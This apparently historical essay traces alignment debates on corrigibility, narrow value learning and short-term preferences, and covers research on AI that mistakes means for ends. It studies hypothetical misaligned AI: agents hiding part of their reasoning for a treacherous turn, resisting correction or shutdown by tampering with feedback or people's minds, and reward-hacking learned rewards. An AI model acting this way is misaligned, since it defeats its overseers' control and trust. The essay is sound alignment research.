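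Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. In his defence, he noted that the 2017 essay had included helping users clarify their preferences as part of corrigibility, which seemed to require nearly human skill at understanding people. Christiano replied that he had meant helping as well as the AI could, with no particular level of skill required. He called Dai's post a reasonable response to his public writing, and a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his current plan.

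Another commenter, Alex Zhu, thought that a well-meaning AI could still cause a catastrophe if it didn't know when to check with its user. He proposed calling an AI "high-impact calibrated" if it recognises the decisions its user would consider high-impact with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. With an ε of 1% and 500 such decisions a year, it would miss about five. Zhu doubted that an AI with a very different mind could learn which decisions these were. He compared such an AI to a new chief executive who doesn't share the founder's understanding of the company.

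Christiano thought simple signs, such as irreversibility and the resources at stake, would usually be enough. It takes little sophistication to notice that a contract binding all one's future behaviour is a big deal, even if judging the contract is very hard. He felt Zhu was imagining an AI that was smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others. Dai asked why that was implausible, since learning through small pieces might work much better in some areas than in others.

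Christiano treated the bank hack as incompetence, which preserved the claim that the AI was corrigible but did not prevent the hack. Dai's objection also casts doubt on the idea that narrow preferences are easy to learn. Maya's preference about Tom concerns one payment this week, yet an AI may need to know a lot about her to get it right. Christiano and Dai both wanted experiments on splitting up tasks, which seem the right way to find out how much is lost when a task is divided into small pieces.

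### Planning ahead for a short-term reward

Zhu had been very confused by Christiano's plans himself. After many conversations with Christiano, Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, tried to clear up the common misunderstandings. In the comments on this FAQ, posted on 1 July 2018, a reader argued that rewarding an agent only for short-term results might not keep it from planning for the long term. The argument had six premises:

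1. Past a certain level of capability, the agents that distillation produces act as expected utility maximisers for short-term rewards from the overseer.
2. If they reason using timeless decision theory, they will in effect optimise for their users' long-term instrumental preferences, because this policy raises the short-term reward they can expect.
3. Agents that maximise discounted future rewards are hopelessly incorrigible.
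4. Such an agent could spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% on whether and how to turn against people.
5. Only a complete understanding of the agent's thinking would reveal that 1%.
6. Nothing like current transparency techniques could provide such an understanding.

An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. An agent using timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed, chooses as if it were settling what every copy of its reasoning does, including copies that have already acted. The commenter didn't explain how this would produce long-term planning, but it could happen as follows. Suppose a fresh copy of Maya's assistant runs each day and gets a reward only for that day. Laying groundwork takes 1 point from today's copy and gives tomorrow's copy 3. A causal reasoner skips the groundwork, since yesterday's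 choice has already been made and tomorrow's reward belongs to another copy. A timeless reasoner notices that yesterday's copy reasoned the same way. If all the copies lay groundwork, each gets 3 − 1 = 2 points, and if none do, each gets 0. So they all lay groundwork, and after a few months their behavior looks a lot like long-term planning.

Christiano called this step "magical thinking", because training would select against a policy that tried to increase its own future reward in this way. The example supports him if training scores each day separately, because Tuesday's copy gets one more point by skipping the groundwork, whatever Monday's copy left behind. But if the designers ran several assistants for a month and kept the one with the highest average score, the one that laid groundwork would win by 2 to 0, without any unusual decision theory. The premise therefore depends on how the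 designers run the training, which the term "short-term reward" doesn't specify.

He didn't think it was very informative to describe the agents as maximisers either. Any agent with consistent preferences between gambles can be viewed that way, and he expected agents to have such preferences very early in training. This doesn't mean that an agent wants the reward. Earlier that year, Christiano had warned against equating a machine-learning system's incentives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise it.

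It also doesn't follow that the agent would be incorrigible. An agent that serves its users' long-term instrumental preferences is doing roughly what Christiano hoped a narrow learner would do when it gathered resources for them. The danger comes if the agent cares about its own future rewards, because it might then get more reward by seizing control of whatever assigns it. Christiano agreed that an agent only pretending to be aligned would be incorrigible. He didn't think timeless decision theory added anything to the usual worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to stop.

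He accepted that an agent hiding 1% of its thinking is the standard threat that safety methods have to deal with, but he disagreed that only a complete understanding would expose it. Adversarial training might expose it, especially if the adversary shares some of the agent's internal workings and can use that same 1% to work out what would trigger it. Verification might check the agent's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs at once. Interpretability might find the calculation in which the agent considers turning on people, without explaining everything else. Transparency techniques therefore have to be good enough to catch dangerous thoughts, which is less than the commenter required.

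The commenter asked whether training would tend to remove the 1% anyway, since an agent that devoted all its thinking to the task should score slightly higher. Christiano didn't think this pressure alone made bad behaviour unlikely. The argument from decision theory seems weak, but a short-term reward doesn't guarantee an agent that plans only for the short term. Christiano was relying on methods he said he hoped would work to produce such an agent.

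### Trying to do what someone wants

On 7 April 2018, Christiano had published a definition of alignment that explains why he treated so many of these problems as mistakes. He wrote that an aligned AI is *trying* to do what its operator wants. He meant this *de dicto* rather than *de re*, so the AI must aim to do whatever the operator wants, but it can be wrong about what that is. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. It still counts as aligned, because it is trying to do what she wants.

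Dai found this hard to apply to larger errors. One example in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* was mindcrime, or running simulations so detailed that the simulated minds suffer. If an AI did this without realising that its user would object, Dai would naturally say it was trying to do something she didn't want. Christiano would say it was trying to do what she wanted but making a moral error. He contrasted this with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, which isn't aligned because it knows that its user doesn't want that. Dai accepted the difference, but asked how badly an AI could misjudge its user's wishes and still count as trying to follow them. Christiano had no formal answer.

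The definition also didn't specify which of Maya's wants the AI should try to satisfy. She may want oranges this morning but, after thinking about her diet, wish she had wanted something else. An AI can try to do what she wants *de dicto* under either interpretation of "wants". Christiano admitted that "what H wants" (H is the human operator) was even more problematic than "trying". In a later comment, he said he used "want" for some hard-to-define idealisation. Another commenter objected that people ordinarily use the word for what someone currently thinks she wants.

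Christiano distinguished alignment from corrigibility. He thought an AI that effectively pursued an indirect definition of his long-term values would probably disempower him in the short term, to expand faster and keep him safer. He would call such an AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility implied alignment, but not the other way around.

### Dai's earlier requests for a definition

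In September 2019, commenting on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Dai asked him to prioritize defining "short-term preferences" and said he had repeatedly suggested this. The requests that can be traced to 2018 are about other terms. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked Christiano to help correct Dai's account of corrigibility by completing a sentence beginning "It actually means". Christiano said he didn't have a simple definition. Dai later wrote that he couldn't tell corrigibility from alignment, and asked for a more formal definition of alignment. He warned that confusion over such a central term could lead to serious policy errors.

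He suggested defining an AI as X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this didn't cover how the AI would behave on a real computer, where its imperfect model of people matters. His own attempt at a definition for the unlimited case used the word "preferences" in curly brackets, as a stand-in for a concept he had yet to define. He thought more precise definitions were useful but less urgent than making progress on the problem, and that they would be easier to find afterwards.

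No request from 2018 for a definition of "short-term preferences" can be found, though Dai commented in many threads and may have made one elsewhere. He may also have been counting his questions about corrigibility as requests for a definition, since answering them fully would have required explaining what short-term preferences were.

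## Narrow value learning, imitation and learning means apart from ends, January 2019

By January 2019, "narrow value learning" had two meanings. Rohin Shah was publishing a sequence of Alignment Forum posts about value learning, which was to include Christiano's essay on the ambitious and narrow approaches. The day before the essay was due to appear, Dai pointed out that Shah had just introduced the term with a different definition from Christiano's, and asked whether this was deliberate.

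### Behaviour in a domain or the user's subgoals

Shah defined a narrow value learner by its behaviour, as a system that does what people want in some limited domain and isn't expected to cope with unfamiliar circumstances. He avoided defining the term by the preferences an AI infers, because some methods produce the right behaviour without representing preferences explicitly. The simplest example is an AI that imitates its supervisor. Shah also included systems that learn from people's preferences about behaviour, and systems that do jobs people would rather avoid, such as handling hot objects.

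By this definition, nearly all existing work on learning preferences was narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano had described a similar divide in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, with practically oriented researchers mostly thinking about the narrow approach and those interested in AI safety for its own sake mostly thinking about the ambitious one.

Christiano had defined a narrow learner as one that learns the subgoals and instrumental values its user is pursuing. Dai read this as excluding imitation and approval-direction, since an AI can copy Maya's actions or predict her ratings without inferring a goal. Under Shah's definition, both are kinds of narrow value learning.

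Shah said he had reused the term intentionally because he thought both definitions described the same thing. He would have counted imitation and approval-direction as narrow value learning under Christiano's definition too. He argued that an imitator or approval-directed agent would have to learn its user's instrumental goals to work well in a domain.

He is probably right about what a good imitator has to know. If Maya always avoids meetings during one colleague's school run, an AI can't predict her bookings in a new week without learning, in some form, that she is trying to avoid that time. But an imitator uses this knowledge only to predict her actions, while a learner in Christiano's sense also uses it to find better plans, such as the room swap.

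The definitions therefore imply different limits on how far an AI can exceed human ability. Christiano's narrow learner can be much better than its user at achieving her subgoals, though it won't replace them with very different ones. Under Shah's definition, the limit depends on how the system learns. An imitator can't do better than its supervisor, but a system that learns from her preferences about behaviour can, because she can often judge a performance she couldn't give herself.

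A commenter on Shah's post described another difference between copying someone and inferring her goal. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the AI can predict the details of X but not of Y. An AI that copies her does X half the time and something crazy the other half, when it tries to do Y and fails. An AI that infers her goal can do X every time, because it can work out that X must be acceptable if she does it. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the AI that infers the goal would stack the blocks slowly instead of copying the failures.

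Shah also ranked narrow learners by the range of situations they can handle. An AI that learns which food a person likes is very specific, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them in the short and long term is very general. The most general would behave well in every possible situation, which sounds a lot like an ambitious learner. Shah admitted that his definitions didn't match exactly, because he had defined ambitious value learning as finding the best behaviour and narrow value learning as producing good behaviour. The most general narrow learner would therefore be an ambitious learner combined with some way of acting on what it had learned.

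"Narrow" in Shah's sense is a matter of degree and does not have to mean short-term. A reader who applies this definition to Christiano's essays will miss the main restriction Christiano intended, which was that the AI leaves ultimate values to its user.

### How much feedback and how many values

Later in the sequence, Shah discussed AI systems that act on their own for a very long time, perhaps centuries. A commenter had thought that ambitious and narrow value learning differed in how much of a person's values the AI learns, but Shah now seemed to be distinguishing them by how much feedback the AI needs. The commenter suggested treating these as two separate questions, which gives a two-by-two grid.

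| | Depends on continuing feedback | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Learns some instrumental values | Books Maya's meetings and adjusts when she complains | Learns from last year's calendar and books the same way from then on |
| Learns all of her values | Plans for the life it thinks she wants and regularly checks its picture with her | Could carry on pursuing her goals after her death |

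Shah replied that his point was more limited. An AI that knows only someone's instrumental values needs feedback to stay on track for centuries, because those values will change. Maya wants a meeting room this year, but in ten years she may have no office. An assistant that has learned nothing about why she wanted the room needs her to tell it about the change.

But if the AI maximises its current estimate of what she wants, it has the same reason to resist correction as other goal-directed agents, and disabling the system that learns from her feedback looks like a good way to pursue its goal.

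The commenter thought this depended on how the designers built the AI, and suggested a few ways to avoid it. The designers could have the AI treat feedback as coming from outside the physical world, so that no physical action seems able to affect the feedback. They could make the penalty for tampering with the learning system larger than anything the AI could gain by tampering. Or they could give more weight to rewards that the learning system is sure about, so that the AI has a reason to keep the system running and let it become surer.

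Shah hadn't thought of the penalty before and found it promising, and he agreed that uncertainty could help. The first suggestion requires the AI to keep believing something false, which seems hard to maintain in a very capable system. The commenter noted that the penalty works only if the AI expects people to keep disapproving of tampering even after it has rearranged their brains. Otherwise it could avoid the penalty by changing their minds.

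### Can an AI value resources without knowing what they are for?

Dai asked a harder question about what an AI would learn when it learned to acquire resources, one of the large instrumental goals that Christiano had hoped a narrow learner could pursue. The AI could learn how much each resource was worth to its user, per gram or another suitable unit, in the circumstances it had seen. Dai thought this would be relatively easy to learn but would generalise badly. Alternatively, the AI could learn the general concept of a resource, which would let it recognise resources in new environments and work out how to trade them off as circumstances changed.

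Suppose Maya's assistant has learned from ten years of purchases that a square metre of office space is worth £300 a year to her and a laptop £600. Then an epidemic sends her staff home. By the values the assistant learned, 50 square metres of empty office are still worth £15,000, as much as 25 laptops, even though her staff now do all their work on laptops.

Dai thought the general concept would be really useful, but he wasn't sure it was realistic. He asked how an AI could judge the relative values of resources in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what people would ultimately use them for.

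The assistant could correct this mistake without knowing much about Maya's terminal values. It only has to learn that she rents the office so that her staff can work, and that their work is a means to something else. But if the epidemic lasts for three years and the assistant has to choose between building up cash and keeping everyone employed, it has to know what she wants the company for. The more unfamiliar the situation, the more the assistant may need to know about her terminal values.

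Shah said he had something closer to the general concept in mind, and that it was reasonable to imagine an AI with roughly human skill at narrow value learning. He also meant this version when he talked about an AI preserving "option value", meaning that it keeps choices open for people to make later. That raises the same difficulty, because nearly every action closes off some choices and opens others. Selling a factory lets Maya buy many other things, but she may lose the chance to make the product she started the company to make.

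Dai was much more sceptical. He argued that people are good at working out each other's instrumental goals because they have a fairly good idea of each other's terminal values. If a friend asks for directions to the nearest pharmacy, it helps to know that people generally want to be well. He then suggested, more charitably, that Shah might have imagined an AI that understood people's terminal values about as well as people do, but used this understanding only to learn narrow goals, much as a human assistant understands what her boss wants from life without trying to maximise it. Later that year, Dai also questioned whether human-level judgement about resources would be enough to keep up with rival AI systems.

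Shah mostly accepted this. He expected the AI to have learned some idea of terminal values. It could predict that people don't want to die, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering and want conscious experience to continue. But it wouldn't be able to turn these predictions into a function it could maximise directly.

This is a concession, since Christiano had presented the narrow approach as a way to avoid such questions. The narrow approach still requires much less than ambitious value learning does. An AI that knows Maya doesn't want to die can put clean water ahead of office furniture in a flood, but it can't tell from that alone how much of her savings she should spend to make her company's products slightly safer. Dai's objection therefore seems strongest when an AI has to make fine trade-offs on a large scale, and much weaker when it is booking meetings.

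But once the AI has a rough idea of what people ultimately want, something has to stop it from acting directly on that idea, and a definition of narrow value learning doesn't. Dai asked whether Shah was in effect describing an explicit algorithm for corrigibility, unlike Christiano's amplification scheme, in which the AI would learn corrigibility from humans. Shah thought this was probably true of most of the hope he was expressing. He liked it better than any other description of his position so far, though it still felt "slightly wrong" and he couldn't say why.

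Shah also hoped, more modestly, that research on narrow value learning might show what properties people want AI systems to have, and so improve later systems that didn't use any of its algorithms. Dai asked for past examples. Shah suggested that Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding the shortest route through a network, might have influenced the design of the internet even though the internet doesn't use it. Dai felt he had needed a lot of guessing and questioning to find out what Shah was hoping for. Shah agreed that an explanation of his hopes belonged in the sequence, and said he had left it out because it was much fuzzier than everything else he had written.

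### When a learner mistakes means for ends

An AI that learns people's instrumental goals also has to learn that those goals are instrumental. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when it doesn't. In the opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

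The formal version distinguishes the *reward* of a state from its *value*. The reward, r, is how good the state is in itself. The value, V, also counts what is likely to follow if the agent acts as well as possible from there. Standing in a queue for a concert, for example, has low reward but may have high value. More exactly, V is the expected sum of present and future rewards, with the best achievable average reward subtracted at each step.

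An AI usually has to work with an estimate of r, written r̂. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V,

for some positive number c, some number k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which makes no difference to which behaviour scores best. β is the degree of conflation. If it is 0.1, the AI's idea of what is good in itself is nine parts reward and one part value. At 1, the AI treats value as if it were reward.

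Their main example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward. At each step there, it can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability, ε. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 for each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, M, and returns it to the common state. The table gives the numbers for M = 20 and ε = 1/30, with values measured from the common state.

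| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 17.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.4 |

The best policy is to keep moving. The agent waits 30 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 32 steps, or about 0.59 per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

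Suppose that r̂ is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a bonus of M/20, or 1, instead of −1. Under r̂, a full cycle earns 21 in 32 steps, about 0.66 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises r̂ therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward.

Whether the M/20 bonus traps the agent depends on how long the agent waits. If it waits only 15 steps on average, a full cycle takes 17 steps and earns about 1.24 per step by the faulty measure, so the agent keeps moving. The bonus traps it only if ε is below 1/19.

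The first theorem in the paper is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst outcome in this example if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers in the table, this happens only if β is above about 9%. The proof guarantees the trap at a conflation of 1% if the average wait is more than 300 steps and the terminal goal is worth more than 90,000 times the unit cost, though less extreme numbers may also be enough. Slight conflation is therefore dangerous only when good outcomes are rare and very valuable.

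An AI that learns from people's choices can easily conflate means with ends. In a common method, which Christiano and others published in 2017, a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. The method is based on the assumption that she compares only the rewards within each stretch, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. For example, someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age.

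Suppose a person compares single steps from the same starting point and chooses based on the difference in value V between the states where they end. The learning method attributes her choices to a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states, it can fit her choices perfectly only if differences in the learned reward r̂ equal differences in V. Then r̂ is the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 1/30, this produces the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.04, so the terminal goal need only be worth slightly more than the reward lost in reaching it.

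If the person compares longer stretches, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues write that this also leads to severe misalignment, but under their first theorem that depends on the size of M and ε.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in a video game, involving agents that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. To finish the level, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to getting a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

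In another game, *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding. It received learned reward for this but scored no points. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward may have been high for almost catching the suspect, which they treat as a separate problem from conflation.

In one of the paper's two hypothetical cases, an AI therapist learns from transcripts of professionals treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. The AI comes to value each minute of resistance for its own sake. Cured patients would leave, so it keeps its patients practising for a minute at a time.

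Shutdown bears more directly on corrigibility. Suppose the user wants an AI to turn itself off, and the AI has learned that steps towards shutdown are good in themselves. It might save its files and close its programs, then reopen them to repeat the process. It would stay on even though it didn't want to survive and its user seemed to approve of all its goals.

The paper proves its theorem about slight conflation only for its three-state example, and says its definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold in real settings. It predicts trouble more broadly where a very good state is hard to revisit, and where an easily repeated state has low reward but high value. It leaves proving this, or finding out how often it happens, to future work.

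### What this means for act-based agents

The trap depends on the AI adding up scores over time, so the result doesn't show that an AI is dangerous whenever it serves someone's instrumental preferences. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains the general problem with adding up instrumental values. An event's instrumental value depends on what it leads to, so the sum may count the same benefit many times. The agent on the ladder, for example, gets credit for the key at every step without ever picking it up.

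An approval-directed agent could use the same human judgements without getting stuck. Suppose it has reached the instrumental goal in the three-state example, and Hugh rates each action by the value of the state it leads to. Moving on leads to a state worth 19.4 and staying leads to one worth 17.8, so the agent moves on. It takes the available action with the highest rating, without trying to maximise its total rating over its lifetime. This supports Christiano's idea of choosing one action at a time, as long as Hugh's judgement is right and the actions are small.

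Research by Knox and others (2024), which Marklund and colleagues discuss, supports the same conclusion with a caveat. If a reward measures exactly how much worse an action is than the best one available, an agent that maximises the total of this reward still behaves optimally. But when the researchers used learned approximations of this measure, agents did badly in a set of test environments. An agent that adds up ratings might go wrong even if the ratings are nearly right.

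A narrow value learner in Christiano's sense has less protection, because it infers an objective and then plans to maximise it. It relies on that objective changing when the user's does. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. A good narrow learner would likewise stop climbing once its user wanted the key. The AI in the theorem can't do this because its r̂ never changes.

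This works well for goals that are soon finished, such as arranging a meeting. It works less well for acquiring resources, which has almost exactly the properties Marklund and colleagues warn about. Money is worth little in itself, is very valuable for what it can buy, and is easy to keep accumulating. Suppose Maya's assistant learns from her twenty years of careful saving that a larger balance is always better. When she finally wants to spend the money on a year off, the assistant may keep finding reasons to wait, because it can't tell from the balance that she has saved enough.

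In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy from his earlier work with Marklund. The learning method assumes that a person choosing between stretches of behaviour considers the value of the state where each stretch ends, not only the rewards within it. The method can then use those choices to try to learn reward and value separately. If this works, the AI will learn that Maya's savings are a means.

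The AI will also have an estimate of which things she wants for their own sake, which narrow value learning was supposed to do without. The remedy therefore supports Dai's suspicion that an AI can't handle people's means very well without learning something about their ends. Means and ends may not always be clearly separable. One researcher has compared goals to genes that evolved early and that later genes came to depend on. People start with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them, and those strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. For example, someone who has saved for forty years may no longer be able to say whether she wants the money for its own sake or for something else.

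Another remedy is for the AI to keep learning while it is in use. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well before doing much damage. Christiano similarly hopes that an AI with a poor model of its user would ask her what to do. But the agent on the ladder has no doubts about its reward, so it has no reason to ask.

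### The limits that come with an instrumental goal

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell were much more optimistic about instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, posted in January 2025, they argued that such goals have inherent limits.

They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, she doesn't care. But she has no cocoa powder, and if the oven melts while she is out getting some, or she smashes the eggs in her hurry to reach the shop, she can't bake the cake. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, so she pursues it without spoiling the other things she needs.

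The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking a cake he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that other dishes might need. He also works with other chefs, so he puts the eggs back where they will look or tells them where the eggs are. Since they all need clean plates and counter space, he tries to leave plenty of both. If the cake were his terminal goal, he might take all the plates.

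Wentworth and Lorell thought this behaviour sounded a lot like corrigibility, and asked whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all. Clean plates are useful for many purposes in a restaurant, and some resources are useful for many purposes in the world. An AI that avoided getting in the way of people trying to obtain and use such resources would mostly avoid getting in their way generally. It would also try to act predictably and make information about its actions easy to obtain. So perhaps designers could give an AI only instrumental goals.

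This is consistent with the results about conflation. The cook in the example knows why she wants cocoa, so she knows to protect the oven. Marklund and colleagues studied an AI that has learned to want the cocoa for its own sake, which would leave out limits such as protecting the oven. A narrow value learner could resemble either one, depending on whether it learns that the cocoa is for the cake. Maya's assistant may use up favours she needs for Wednesday if it learns only that she wants a meeting on Tuesday, but if it also learns why she wants the meeting, it can recognise that the favours matter too.

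Max Harms, who also posts as Raelifin, objected that the other chefs are working towards the same ends. The argument about being predictable and visible applies only to them. He wrote that two agents that know they share an end will naturally want to coordinate, so the idea of an instrumental goal isn't really needed to explain their behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell had noted that the chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city, and they relied on widely useful resources to extend his consideration to strangers.

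A commenter on the post distinguished two ways an agent can avoid ruining its larger plans. It can check in advance whether an action would interfere with its final goal, which requires having one, or it can keep to local and reversible changes, which doesn't. The second way takes less work when an agent pursues many subgoals at once, because the agent doesn't have to check every combination of actions. The commenter doubted that strict limits of this kind would appear much in practice, and Wentworth and Lorell's side didn't insist on them either.

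Another participant imagined a powerful AI that assigns a virtual price to everything it uses, from iron ore to an hour of a robot's time. Each part could then make its own decisions by looking for a profit at those prices, without calculating the effect on every other part. Corrigibility would mean something like respecting the property rights in this system, including its charges for noise, heat and pollution.

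This leads back to Dai's question from 2019. In the mathematics of allocation, the price of a resource is how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit of it. If an extra hour of oven time lets the restaurant earn £40 more, an hour is worth £40. This price can't be defined without some measure of the result. An AI with no terminal goal would have to take its prices from what other people want, and those wants don't always determine a single set of prices. One commenter pointed to two social media sites, each worth more to a user when more people are on it. Everyone could settle on either site, and prices would differ depending on which.

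Wentworth and Lorell proposed working out mathematically what limits come with a subproblem, and training many copies of a system to work together on shared tasks, but they offered no experiment or formal result. Their argument makes it more plausible that serving someone's means could be safe, but so far the examples work because the agent knows about the end or shares it with the agents around it.

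Wentworth and Lorell's proposal also differs from an act-based agent in practice. A commenter worried that strict limits would either break or paralyse the AI, since almost any useful action gets in someone's way. A corrigible agent, such as Maya's assistant, can avoid paralysis by checking with the person it works for when an action looks unusually hard to reverse. The AI that Wentworth and Lorell imagined may not have such a person.

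## The demand for a definition and the charge of equivocation, August–September 2019

In January 2019, Dai doubted that an AI could judge what resources were worth without knowing what people wanted them for. That summer he asked the more basic question of what "short-term preferences" meant.

Evan Hubinger's post of 22 August 2019, *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, prompted the demand for a definition. Hubinger wanted a safety property that an overseer could check by inspecting an AI model, since checking its behaviour would mean testing every possible input. One candidate was Christiano's idea of an agent that respects people's short-term preferences, including those about how to modify it. Hubinger pictured a model with a "pointer" to these preferences. The pointer might be slightly wrong at first, but the model would trust the human's beliefs about what she wants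 more than its own, so it would want to fix the pointer. He wrote that this would work only if it was not too hard to find a model that has a notion of short-term preferences, as opposed to long-term ones, and accepts corrections to that notion.

Dai asked whether Hubinger understood the term any better than he did. He wanted to see:

1. a definition of "short-term preferences";
2. a verifiable way for a model to learn only a person's short-term preferences, or to tell them apart from her long-term ones after learning both;
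3. an explanation of why serving people's own understanding of their short-term preferences is good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe.

Dai guessed from Christiano's earlier writing that the term meant things like "gain resources" and "keep me in control". But people can be badly wrong about both. Someone who doesn't realise that a thing is valuable may have no preference for getting more of it. She may also lose control without noticing, for instance because an argument on the internet or from her own AI has changed her mind. Meanwhile, rival AI systems would act on a superhuman understanding of what leads to long-term success.

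Nobody replied directly to these requests under the post. When Dai asked separately what "act-based corrigibility" meant, Hubinger said he couldn't give a definition he'd be happy with because he didn't think one existed yet, though he still thought the phrase referred to something real. In a later chat, it turned out that he had been using it for both a way of making an AI corrigible and the kind of corrigibility that results.

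Christiano partly answered the first request in September by saying which senses of "short" he meant. His answer to the third was that the AI wouldn't be limited to the user's own understanding. No one answered the second. Hubinger's pointer shows how a model might correct a mistaken idea of what someone wants, but it would work equally well for a model that pointed at that person's long-term hopes. It doesn't help anyone find out whether a model has learned short-term preferences or long-term hopes.

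### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano answered the third request in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, his 16 September post about competition between humans and unaligned AI. He hoped that if unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99%, at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like.

He took the argument for this from Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and able to gain influence as effectively as it does. All hundred players are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the humans keep their 99%.

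The strategy-stealing assumption allows the groups to keep up. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money, for example, is flexible, and an aligned AI can earn it exactly as the unaligned one does and pay it into a different account.

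The name "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. So if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The first player doesn't need to watch her opponent and copy him to use this argument. Dai had taken the name more literally, and suggested "strategy matching" instead.

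The assumption would help act-based agents a great deal, because it would let them compete without knowing anyone's ultimate values. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* gives what it calls a caricature of Christiano's view, in which activity divides into a phase of maximising influence and a phase of fulfilling values. If every strategy divides like this, an AI can do well in the first phase while people are still deciding which values to fulfil in the second.

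Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true, but he thought it was close enough that people could mostly act as if it were. He listed eleven ways it could fail. For example, a group with 1% of the influence might threaten to destroy the world unless it got half, and the majority couldn't use the same threat. Or an AI with 1% of the resources might spend all of them on the long-run future while humans spent only a tenth of theirs, so the AI would account for about 9% of that spending.

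He thought the most important way it could fail was through a failure of AI alignment. If all clever AI systems inevitably tried to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

### What happens when the user is wrong

Dai thought that act-based agents would have trouble competing even if they were aligned. Users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI that respects those mistakes would do much worse than one that understands its user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs could exploit the mistakes. Dai called this a "fundamental tension" between respecting the user's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long term.

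Suppose Maya's company competes with one run by an unaligned AI, and the rival is buying small, loss-making ports. In ten years these ports will handle most of the region's shipping, but Maya thinks they are a waste of money. If her assistant respects her view, the rival gets the ports. If the assistant buys them anyway, she keeps up with the rival, but the assistant has gone against her current preference.

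The tension also affects strategy-stealing more directly. One mistake people make is failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and Dai didn't see how an AI that respected this limitation could devise a strategy to match it. Unless someone could describe what the human and the AI would be doing, and how it was both corrigible and competitive, he thought it was unjustified to treat successful strategy-stealing as the default.

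Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong sort of preference in mind. He meant something more like telling the AI to make money and keep the user in charge of the business and whatever it earns, rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". He wrote that "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" would be even better. He added that this probably wasn't the response Dai was looking for, and that he mostly intended to give up on communicating about it for now because it seemed too hard.

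This removes one kind of mistake. If Maya's preference is to make money, and the car company was only her guess about how, an AI that opens a profitable bakery chain instead has served her preference. Likewise, an AI serving her preference for influence can buy the ports. But her opinion of the ports no longer decides whether the AI may buy them, whereas in 2015 the AI wasn't supposed to take an action if she couldn't see the point of it.

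In another part of the same discussion, Dai asked what the aligned AI would be doing when it "stole" a strategy. The unaligned AI finds its plan by working backwards from a long-term goal, which the aligned AI doesn't have. Christiano said the aligned AI would look for a plan good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about her, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a plan useful for many different long-term goals.

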